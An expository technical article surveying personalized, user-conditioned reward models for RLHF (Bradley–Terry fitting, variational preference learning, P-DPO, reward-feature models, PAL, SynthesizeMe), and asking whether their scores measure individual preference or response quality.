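# Personalized and annotator-conditioned reward models: whether they measure preference or quality

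## What a reward model's score is taken to mean

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, so that they tend to produce responses that score high. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers build the reward model from human judgments. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person picks, and train the reward model to predict those picks.

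Most reward models pool everyone's choices and give each response one score, written r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. A user-conditioned reward model adds the person judging, u, so its score is r(x, y, u), and the same response can score high for one person and low for another. This makes it hard to ignore an old ambiguity about whether the score measures preference or quality. Scores that differ between people are unremarkable if they measure how much each person likes the response, but if they measure how good it is, we need to explain how the quality of the same response can depend on who reads it.

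### From comparisons to a score

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave it what became its standard form. OpenAI turned GPT-3, which mostly just continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team split each ranking into pairs with a winner and a loser. To build the reward model, the team took a language model and replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

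The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between picks and scores. For two responses A and B to a prompt x, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Put the other way round, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks the first response over the second. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

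loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response the annotator picked and y_l the one the annotator passed over. The loss is close to zero when the winner's score is far ahead and large when the loser's is.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every response's score changes no prediction, and a single score means nothing on its own. For this reason, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, advise reading a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

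In the last step, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model therefore comes to produce more of whatever the score tracks, even where that reflects a flaw in the reward model. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since without one it can drift toward text that exploits such flaws.

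### Two readings of one formula

On the descriptive reading, a reward model's score summarizes what people prefer and does not estimate anything beyond those preferences. On the quality reading, the score estimates how good a response is. People's choices are evidence of that quality, so a label can be mistaken.

Writers on the subject switch between treating the score as a measure of preference and as a measure of quality. Liu and colleagues describe the reward both as measuring the quality of a response and as a latent utility inferred from preferences. Their running example comes from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's ratings of language model responses. A person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and notes that this may have changed, and the person picks Ramaphosa. It is natural to call that answer better because it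 was correct. If the question had been how to word a birthday message, the choice would look like taste, but the loss would treat the label the same way.

The history of the Bradley-Terry formula does not settle whether its scores measure preference or quality either. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts that Ernst Zermelo worked it out in 1928 to rate chess players, and that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Researchers have since applied it to journal citations, animal behaviour, wine tasting and the choice of fonts. A chess player plausibly has a strength, so a result can be called wrong when the stronger player loses, but it is harder to say what would make a choice between fonts wrong.

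Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty ways of motivating the formula, and two derivations from the reward modelling literature match the two readings almost exactly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) assume that every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value plus a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula, and anyone who picks the response of lower true value has made an error. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) instead give each annotator a separate utility function and add random noise at the moment of choice. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, each annotator's choices follow the same formula, without any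 assumption of a true value. Dong, Yu and Poupart still describe the pooled score as a measure of response quality.

With three or more responses, the derivations are not always equivalent. Suppose three annotators rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Two out of three then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores reproduces these proportions, because score gaps around a loop must add up to zero, while the votes require three gaps of ln 2 each. Dong and colleagues use a cycle of this kind to show that one score per response can fail to fit a mixed group however much detail the model takes in. A cycle rules out a single true value with simple logistic noise, but a defender of the quality reading can still suppose that a true value exists and that annotators err in a more complicated pattern.

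A more cautious account needs neither reading. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the data as encoding the probability that one response beats another in a given context, however that probability came about. Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predictions lie closest to those probabilities. This account is correct, but it leaves open what the probabilities represent.

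### What a 60/40 split can hide

Suppose that 60% of the pooled labels favour response A over response B. The score gap that fits best is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Each person could be picking A six times out of ten, or 60% of people could always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. A personal score would add nothing in the first case, because 0.41 already describes each person, but in the second case 0.41 doesn't describe anyone.

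*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no test on anonymous forced choices can reliably tell such crowds apart, however many labels are collected. The paper also points out that forced choices hide ties. If 80% of people see no difference and pick at random because they must choose, while the other 20% always choose A, A again gets 60% of the choices. A developer should average out noise in one case, personalize in another and offer a "no preference" button in the last.

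Asking the same person the same question twice helps. For the three crowds the arithmetic is as follows.

| Crowd | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier pick |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers 60/40 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always A, 40% always B | 48% | 0% |
| 80% indifferent, 20% always A | 48% | 40% |

The gap between the two columns measures how much of the disagreement is stable from person to person. Saravanan and colleagues show that it equals half the variance, across people, in how strongly each leans toward A, on a scale from −1 to 1. (It cannot separate indifference from mild differences in leaning, hence the button.)

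This is the technical motive for conditioning a reward model on the person. Real datasets rarely contain the ideal repeated labels for the same comparison. Most InstructGPT comparisons, for example, have a label from only one contractor because of cost. A model therefore has to find the pattern across different prompts. An annotator who chose the shorter response in nine pairs will probably choose it in the tenth. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, a method that needs only several labels from the same annotator.

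Grouping labels by person has limits. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that a finite number of pairwise choices from each person does not determine the underlying preferences, even with infinitely many people, whereas rankings of three or more responses do. A stable difference between people also may not be a difference in taste, since the 40% who always pick B may all share one misconception. Repeated labels would show that these people are consistent, but they could be consistently wrong. Saravanan and colleagues explicitly decline to treat all persistent disagreement as legitimate pluralism. Labels grouped by person can show whether people differ, but not whether the descriptive reading or the quality reading is correct.

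### Pooling as a vote

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when annotators differ, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives, averaged over all alternatives and all voters. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any response any score. The paper calls anything that affects a label but never reaches the reward model "hidden context", and the annotator's identity is a leading case.

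A Borda count records which response wins each comparison but not by how much. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave it out, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. Mentioning the grant would produce a higher average benefit. Rankings by Borda count and by average benefit agree when hidden differences behave like evenly spread noise that is the same for every response, and in that case interpreting the score as quality does little harm. But no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case.

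Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second reverses the long and short values, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so they rank first even though every type of reader values them at only 1.

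Another of their examples is harder to reconcile with either reading. Two types of user disagree about two responses, and a third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. If its share rises to 4%, the other two swap places in the ranking, although nobody's preferences have changed. Neither the quality of an answer nor, presumably, a description of what people want should depend on which other answers are in the dataset. A pooled score is closer to an election result because it depends on which alternatives are included and how often they are sampled.

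*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response, for instance as a mean and a variance, instead of the single number an ordinary reward model gives. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The text accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 with the harmlessness labels alone, but 0.53 with the mixture, so the method detected the hidden difference. It shows where judgments diverge but not who holds which view, so, as Poddar and colleagues object, it cannot predict the score for a particular person.

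### Annotators and users

An annotator labels training data, and a user is the person the finished system later serves. They are the same person when people rate answers to their own questions, but for InstructGPT they were different people. The annotators were contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They judged responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, and were instructed to infer what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator's guess could differ from the customer's intention, and say that the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people".

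Within that group, it mattered fairly little which contractor did the labeling. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for those included. But OpenAI had selected the contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the small drop is weak evidence of how much users in general differ.

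In r(x, y, u), u can therefore stand for either the annotator or the user, and how to use it depends on how the score is read. On the quality reading, knowing the annotator helps to interpret the label. If an annotator tends to favour confident answers about drug doses whether or not they are correct, a developer can discount those picks and serve everyone the same corrected answer. On the descriptive reading, the same pattern is a preference, and a reward model conditioned on the annotator's past picks will score the confident answer higher when that annotator returns as a user.

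## How reward models are conditioned on a user

A user-conditioned reward model r(x, y, u) takes a representation of the user, u, as numbers or text. Researchers have used entries in a table of known users, numbers computed from a person's past choices, and written descriptions. The representation affects how much data each person has to supply and what the model can do for someone who was not in the training data.

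### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, uses a reward model made of an encoder and a decoder that train together. The encoder computes a latent user variable, z, from a few comparisons that a person has already made. The decoder then uses z to score a response y to a prompt x, giving r(x, y, z).

Suppose a person has judged eight pairs of responses. A pretrained language model converts each response, together with its prompt, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. A small network merges the winner's and loser's vectors for each pair, and an attention layer, which learns how much weight to put on each pair, combines the eight results. The output is a normal distribution over z instead of a single value, with a mean and a variance for each of the several hundred numbers in z. If the person picked the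 shorter response five times out of eight, they may like brevity or may have had other reasons, and a large variance can represent that uncertainty.

To score a new response, the model draws a value of z from this distribution, attaches it to the response's vector and passes the result through another small network. As before, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of responses A and B into a probability, written P(A preferred to B | z) because it depends on z.

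Ideally, training would maximize the probability of each person's labels averaged over every possible z, but nobody can compute that average in practice. VPL maximizes an easier quantity, which with β = 1 never exceeds the logarithm of that probability:

average of log P(label | z) − β × KL(q(z | choices), p(z)).

The part before the minus sign is high when the inferred z makes the person's labels easy to predict. The part after it is a penalty. Here q is the distribution that the encoder produces for this person, and p, the prior, is the distribution for someone about whom nothing is known, for instance a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p. For one dimension of z with mean m and variance v it equals

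½(m² + v − 1 − ln v).

This is zero when m = 0 and v = 1, and it rises to 2 when m = 2 and v = 1. Encoding information about the person therefore adds a penalty, weighted by β, so training favors including that information only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

Another difficulty is scale. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced scores of very different sizes, which disrupts the training of a single system for many people. The probabilities that come out of the Bradley–Terry formula do not have this problem. They therefore replaced the raw score of a response with the average predicted probability that it beats a sample of other responses:

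scaled score of A = average over B of P(A preferred to B | z).

Every score then lies between 0 and 1. The result is a Borda count with a single voter, so it depends on which alternatives are in the sample, just as the pooled score does. Even on a common range, a score of 0.8 may not represent the same benefit to two people. The rescaling helped in simulated robot tasks, such as steering through a maze to each user's favourite spot, but the team did not try it on language models.

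Every user in the language experiments was simulated. For a dataset called Pets, GPT-4 wrote sentences about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. The two users both liked birds best and rabbits least, but they ranked dogs and cats in opposite orders. The other datasets came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had graded for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. Each user picked the response with the higher grade on one of these criteria. One of these datasets had two users, for helpfulness and honesty, and another had a user for each of the four criteria. The table gives the held-out accuracy, in percent, of reward models built on GPT-2, a small language model.

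| Reward model | Pets, all pairs | Pets, dogs against cats | Two UltraFeedback users | Four UltraFeedback users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 94.9 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| Distributional preference learning | 95.0 | 70.6 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

With the larger Llama 2 model, VPL reached 76.4% on the two-user data and the pooled model 47.2%.

Most of that gap comes from how the two-user data was built. The team had removed every pair on which the two users agreed, so any single ranking is right for one of them and wrong for the other, and a pooled model cannot beat 50%. The result shows that VPL can use eight choices to tell two simulated users apart, but not how much personalization would add where people agree about many responses. When the team trained on a single user, VPL scored 77.2% and the pooled model 77.0%, so VPL's added complexity did not reduce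 accuracy.

It is also debatable whether these users differ in their preferences. Each of them applies a criterion of quality, so z stands for that criterion. Someone who thinks reward models measure quality could therefore accept the whole experiment without conceding that quality varies from person to person.

Poddar and colleagues also tested noisy answers by flipping some of the choices given to the encoder. VPL still outperformed the pooled model when a quarter of the choices were flipped, but only matched it when half were flipped, at which point the choices carry no information. The published settings give β as 0.0 for the UltraFeedback data, so the penalty was switched off in the harder language experiments.

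### When the score stops depending on the person

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often stops using z altogether. The encoder gives everyone nearly the same distribution, the decoder scores responses without regard to it, and what remains is a pooled reward model with unused parts. This is posterior collapse, a failure already familiar from other models that pair an encoder with a decoder. (The posterior is the distribution over z after taking a person's choices into account.)

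Kim and Kim suggest two causes of the collapse. A few noisy choices between long texts are hard to compress, so early in training z is mostly noise and the decoder predicts better without it. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict what most people pick. Once the decoder ignores z, encoding information about the person no longer improves its predictions, and the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by returning the prior for everyone. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, though, because on two-user data, a version of VPL built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at the smallest of three values of β but not at the two larger ones.

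To compare working and collapsed encoders, Kim and Kim inverted users' choices by swapping the winner and loser in each pair. If an invented user, Nadia, picks the shorter response in all eight of her pairs, her inverted counterpart always picks the longer one. An encoder that responds to the choices should place the two far apart. On the Pets data, a working encoder gave users and their inverted counterparts means of opposite sign and almost identical variances. In a collapsed encoder, swapping the choices changed neither the means nor the variances.

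Swap-guided preference learning turns this observation into an extra term in the training loss:

guidance loss = ½(1 + cos(m, m′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(l, l′)).

Here m and l are the vectors of means and log-variances for the real person, and m′ and l′ are those for the imaginary opposite. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, so the loss is lowest when the two mean vectors point in opposite directions and the two log-variance vectors point the same way. The constant η, which is 0.1 in the main experiments, sets the weight of the log-variances.

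The method also reshapes the distribution of z in two steps, because a normal distribution has a single peak and fits poorly when a person's choices suit two quite different profiles. Each step shifts z using only the information that reverses when the choices are inverted, and stretches it using only the information that stays the same. The decoder uses z to rescale and shift the response's vector, instead of just receiving z alongside the response, so that an uninformative z can have little effect.

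Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably between people. The inversion test is not enough on its own because it reverses preferences that everyone shares as well as personal ones. An encoder that captured only a universal liking for birds would pass the inversion test but give all real users the same z.

On data with four simulated users, VPL had no active units at any of the three values of β, with either of two Llama models. With the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, VPL predicted 57.1% of choices correctly, about the same as the pooled model's 57.4%. Swap-guided learning reached 62.2%, with 96% of its units active. Two of its changes together produced most of that improvement: reshaping the distribution gave 59.1% on its own, and adding the guidance loss raised this to 62.1%.

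The two-user results are less impressive. With the larger model, 91% of VPL's units were active, yet it predicted 62.7% of choices, against 62.6% for the pooled model. So z can vary from person to person without helping to predict their choices. Swap-guided learning predicted 63.7%. These gains are much smaller than the one Poddar and colleagues reported for two users of the same kind (75% against 50%), probably because the data differ. The pooled model could not get 62% right if the users disagreed on every pair. When they often agree, knowing who is choosing adds about one percentage point.

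### A learned vector for each user

An encoder is unnecessary if the developer already knows who is who. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give every user in the training data a number and let the model learn a vector, or embedding, for each. The framework is called personalized RLHF, or P-RLHF. The version that the team tested, P-DPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), so the language model's own probabilities supply the score:

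r(x, y, u) = c × log[π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)].

Here π is the language model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and c is a constant that controls how far π may move from π₀. A response scores high for user u if training has made it more likely for that user. The user's embedding is added as a few vectors in front of the prompt, which act like ten extra words about the user.

Li and colleagues offer two main ways to build a user's embedding. One adds a separate offset for each person to a shared starting point, e_u = e₀ + o_u. The other makes each person's embedding a weighted combination of the same K vectors, which needs fewer numbers per person and suits a population with recurring types of people. The model also receives any text people have written about themselves.

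The shared vector e₀ represents a generic user, who stands in for strangers. To train it, the method uses every label twice:

loss = α × loss(u) + (1 − α) × loss(generic user).

Both parts of the loss have the usual Bradley–Terry form. In the part weighted by α, the score depends on the user who gave the label. The other part uses the same label to train the generic user, as if the labeler were unknown. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary pooled training. The experiments with simulated users use α = 0.5.

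One of these experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. The team replaced the real choices of the ten annotators with the most labels, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries.

Li and colleagues consider this behaviour correct, and their derivation is sound. If someone picks the shorter response every time, the Bradley–Terry formula can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite score gap, and the shortest possible response is an empty one. But hardly anyone who keeps choosing the shorter of two summaries wants no summary. The labels fit both a preference for shorter text no matter what it leaves out and a preference for summaries of about 30 words, and the model extrapolated from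 the first.

The later experiments were closer to real use. For six simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, level of detail and tone, P-DPO's responses beat those of a pooled DPO model about 91% of the time. They also won 70% of comparisons with a model whose prompt stated the user's preference, which P-DPO had to infer. However, GPT-4 both supplied the training labels and judged the responses, so part of the gain may come from a closer fit to GPT-4's simulation of each user.

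On PRISM, which contains choices by real people, P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of comparisons with a pooled DPO model that had the same written profiles. The test covered 76 responses for 20 participants, with GPT-4o playing each participant as the judge, and ties counted as wins for both sides. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 of the original participants to judge for themselves in *PRISM-X*, and training on individual data brought only marginal gains over pooled training.

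### Shared features and personal weights

With a free embedding for each person, the model has to learn what every dimension does to every response. Another group of designs limits the personal part to a short list of weights. The reward-feature model of Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, is the simplest:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) × φ₁(x, y) + … + w_d(u) × φ_d(x, y).

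The features φ describe the response and are the same for everyone. The weights w measure how much person u likes or dislikes each feature. Training on many people's labels produces both, and nobody has to name the features in advance or explain their choices. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only the d weights need to be learned. Fitting them is a standard logistic regression, with a single best solution that a small computer can find.

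Learned features have no labels, but for illustration suppose there are two, completeness and length (in hundreds of words). A 100-word answer has the features (2, 1) and a 400-word answer (3, 4). A typical user weights them (1, 0.1), so the short answer scores 2.1 and the long one 3.4. The gap of 1.3 gives a 79% chance that a typical user prefers the long answer, but Nadia picks the short one.

Gradient descent, the usual way to fit such weights, changes them in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. The short answer had a 21% predicted chance of being chosen and differs from the long one by (−1, −3). With a step size of 0.3, the change is 0.3 × (1 − 0.21) × (−1, −3), and Nadia's weights become (0.76, −0.61). The predicted chance that she would pick the short answer rises to 74%.

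Her weight on completeness has fallen too, although she may value completeness as much as anyone. The short answer she chose was also less complete, and one choice isn't enough to separate the effects of length and completeness. If she next compares two answers of equal length and picks the one that is a point more complete, the weight moves back up to 0.86. The quality of a personal score therefore depends heavily on which pairs the person sees. For VPL, Poddar and colleagues proposed choosing the pairs that would reveal the most about z. In a simulated robot task, this achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

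Barreto and colleagues note that two other teams proposed the same architecture at the same time. One of them, Bose and colleagues, calls its version LoRe, for low-rank reward modeling. "Low-rank" refers to a table of rewards with one row per person and one column per response. The formula makes every row a mixture of the same d rows of features, so the table's rank is at most d, however many people it covers.

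The features have to come from training that distinguishes between people. Barreto and colleagues trained a pooled reward model and then refitted its last layer for each person. With ten choices per person, the refitted model did no better than the original pooled model. Pooled training does not push a model to represent a feature that some people like and others dislike equally, so that information is lost before the last layer is refitted. On UltraFeedback users like those of Poddar and colleagues, the reward-feature model predicted 61.6% of choices, about the same as the 61.5% published for VPL.

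PAL, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, also combines a shared part with personal weights, but its score measures distance. It adapts the ideal point model, which psychologists developed in the 1950s. Each person has an ideal response, a point in the same space as the real responses, and likes a response more the closer it lies to that point:

r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖², where a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K.

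All users share a function f and a small number of prototypes, p₁ to p_K. The function maps responses into a space in which distance reflects how similar they seem to people, and the prototypes are typical ideal points in that space. A person's ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In a second version, the ideal changes with the prompt, so the same person can want short answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice.

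Suppose length is the only dimension and the two prototypes are at 100 and 500 words. The average user, with weights of one half each, has an ideal of 300 words. In hundreds of words, the 100-word answer is 2 away from this ideal and scores −4, while the 400-word answer is 1 away and scores −1. The gap of 3 gives the long answer a 95% chance of being chosen. Nadia's choices shift her weights to 0.75 and 0.25, which puts her ideal at 200 words. The short answer now scores −1 and the long one −4, so the short answer has a 95% chance of being chosen.

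In PAL, an empty answer would score −4 for Nadia, the same as the 400-word answer, because both are 200 words from her ideal length. In the reward-feature model, her weight on length is negative, so every cut raises the score unless it makes the answer less complete. P-DPO produced empty summaries for users with similar labels. Nadia's choices could be the same in all three cases, so the scores for answers unlike any she has judged depend largely on the form of scoring function the developer chose.

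Chen and colleagues tested PAL on real human choices using Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of preferences between generated images. PAL predicted 70.5% of the choices on a clean test set, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model, and had far fewer trained parameters. But it could beat the earlier model with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same ideal, so the improvement was not due to personalization. The team's explanation is that labellers of such datasets follow strict instructions, so their labels reflect the instructions more than their own tastes. A personal term improves predictions only when the dataset contains differences between users. When the team added red and blue colour filters to the images and invented one group of users for each colour, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model.

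### Descriptions in words

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a short description, or persona, of a user from their past choices. They then put the persona in the prompt of a model that judges responses. The method uses no user vector and needs no labels beyond the 5 to 15 comparisons that a person typically supplies.

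A choice shows which response a person preferred but not why, as with Nadia's short and less complete answer. Inferring the reason is the hard part, which Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. SynthesizeMe does this by testing guesses. A language model receives one of the person's past pairs without the label, reasons about which response the person might prefer, and predicts the choice. The method discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this with ten random selections of the person's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the person's other choices. The language model then writes the persona from these explanations. Nadia's persona might describe her as busy and wanting the answer without background. A last round of ten trials selects a few of her past comparisons to include with the persona as examples.

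An advantage of a written persona is that the user can read it and object to it. It also works with commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain. It raised the accuracy of a language model judge by 4.4% on one of two datasets in a benchmark that the team built from real users. P-GenRM, another method of this kind, writes out scoring criteria for the user.

The explanations are still guesses, and a wrong one can easily pass a test based on so few choices. Suppose three of Nadia's pairs are available for checking. An explanation that predicts no better than a coin toss has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. Among ten independent explanations of this kind, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets all three right, and the resulting persona would read as plausibly as a correct one.

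### What a newcomer gets

The designs differ most in how they treat someone whose choices were not in the training data.

| Design | What it needs to know about a person | What it does with a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| VPL and swap-guided learning | A few comparisons, up to eight in the language experiments | Runs them through the encoder, with no retraining |
| P-DPO | An identity from the training data, a written profile, or both | Treats the person as the generic user, plus any profile |
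| PAL | Comparisons, to set K mixing weights | Starts from the average user, then fits the weights |
| Reward-feature models and LoRe | Comparisons, to set d feature weights | Fits the weights while the features stay fixed |
| SynthesizeMe | About 5 to 15 comparisons | Writes a persona and selects examples |

Chen and colleagues compared PAL with P-DPO on Reddit summaries labelled by length. For users in the training data, PAL scored 92.8% and P-DPO 91.0%. For new users, PAL reached 91.6% after ten comparisons from each, while P-DPO stayed at 55.3%, the same as an ordinary pooled DPO model. P-DPO had no way to use the new users' comparisons, so the gap mainly shows how much being able to use them matters. The task was also a very easy test of personalization, since every user wanted either long summaries or short ones.

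In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as length and number of adverbs, and simulated users who like or dislike each one, giving 8,192 possible users. After seeing ten choices from each of 500 new users, the reward-feature model predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, received the same ten choices as examples in the prompt and did no better than chance. This is a reason for caution about methods that rely on a language model to work out what a person likes, although a taste for adverbs is probably harder to guess than most real people's preferences, and today's models are much stronger.

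The composition of the training data limits how well any of these methods can serve a new user. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's accuracy on its training data can differ from its accuracy on the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, part of that gap remains however many labels each one provides, and it disappears only as the number of annotators grows. On this measure, a developer with a budget for 10,000 labels would do best to collect them from as many people as possible. But a person who gives only one label reveals almost nothing about their own weights.

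Chen and colleagues derive a complementary result for a simple version of PAL. If enough people contribute comparisons for learning f and the prototypes, the number each newcomer must supply grows with the number of prototypes and not with the much larger number of dimensions in the text vectors. Newcomers need fewer comparisons because PAL assumes they resemble mixtures of people already in the data. With prototypes at 100 and 500 words, PAL can find an ideal anywhere in between, but a newcomer who wants 20-word answers will get an ideal of 100 words, no matter how many comparisons they make.

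## The view that the score describes what each person prefers

VPL, PAL and the other designs represent a person in different ways, but they all learn from that person's choices. A natural conclusion is that the resulting score measures only what the person prefers. In a typical example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one, and a user-conditioned model can rank a different reply first for each. The example doesn't require a judgment about which reply is better.

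### The argument and its extra premise

Suppose that Nadia picks a short answer over a long one nine times out of ten, and that another user, Omar, picks the long one just as often. The argument for the descriptive reading starts from three premises.

1. Training fits the score to predict the label that person u gives.
2. When two people label a pair in opposite ways, the ideal model ranks the pair differently for each of them, and neither prediction is a mistake.
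3. A score for the quality of the response alone cannot rank one pair both ways.

A user-conditioned score therefore does not measure the quality of the response alone. Premise 1 just describes the loss, and premise 3 is arithmetic. The Bradley–Terry formula gives Nadia a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of the short answer, and gives Omar the same gap in favour of the long one. If q(x, y) is a quality score that does not depend on the reader, then q(x, short) − q(x, long) is a single number and cannot be both 2.2 and −2.2. Multiplying q by a different positive number for each person would not resolve this, because it changes the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher.

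This is a modest conclusion, since the score could still depend on the quality of the response together with some fact about the person. Anyone who wants to conclude that the score reports only preference needs a further premise:

4. What varies between people is what they like, and not their skill at judging or their circumstances.

Nadia may simply like brevity. But perhaps the long answer contains an error that she noticed and Omar missed. Or perhaps she needs something quick at work while he is studying for an exam, so that each picked the answer that served them better. The labels would be the same in every case, and so would the scores. Premises 1 to 3 hold throughout, but premise 4 holds only if the difference is a liking for brevity. Most of the dispute about what a user-conditioned score means is therefore a dispute about premise 4. (Even premise 4 covers only the differences between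 people. Someone could accept it and still think that whatever their scores have in common tracks quality.)

Poddar and colleagues come close to asserting premise 4. They say their argument is less about human irrationality than about divergence between "potentially rational preferences". One of their examples is a robot that puts away dishes, and people do differ in how they like their kitchens arranged. But they also suggest that the latent user variable might stand for a person's lived experience, which affects what people know as well as what they like. The training formula is the same whether the variable reflects what people like or what they know, so support for premise 4 has to come from outside the model.

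### What disagreement between annotators can mean

Researchers who label text and images have had a version of this dispute for years. They usually collect several labels for each item and treat the majority's label as the ground truth. Perspectivists object that this discards the valuable information in labelers' disagreements. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) contrasts their view with that of earlier researchers, who treated disagreement as a problem to minimize.

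Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish weak from strong perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item and then combine them into one. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels through training or evaluation, for instance by copying an item into the training set once for every label it received. By this definition, a user-conditioned reward model is strongly perspectivist, because its developers never reduce the labels to a single verdict.

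But the definition concerns what researchers do with labels, regardless of why the labels differ. Basile and colleagues recommend perspectivism for medicine too, where agreement can be very low. They cite agreement of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia, a restricted blood supply, from recordings of brain activity, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This low agreement doesn't make the grade of a tumour a matter of preference. Basile and colleagues also warn that on complex items most raters can be wrong and the real experts a minority.

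Later versions add a claim about correctness. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, used about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 American adults to train a classifier that predicts how different groups will evaluate an image. In her account, weak perspectivists assume that there is a correct answer and that some annotators come closer to it, while strong perspectivists hold that several valid answers coexist and that correctness is relative to a group. *Whose Values?* (2025) takes a similar position on which values a social media post expresses, and calibrates the labels to each individual. Both positions go beyond describing what each person prefers, because even if correctness is relative to a group, a member of that group can presumably get the answer wrong. Sirotkina also limits the strong form to evaluative matters such as tone, and warns that on factual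 tasks it may model noise as a perspective.

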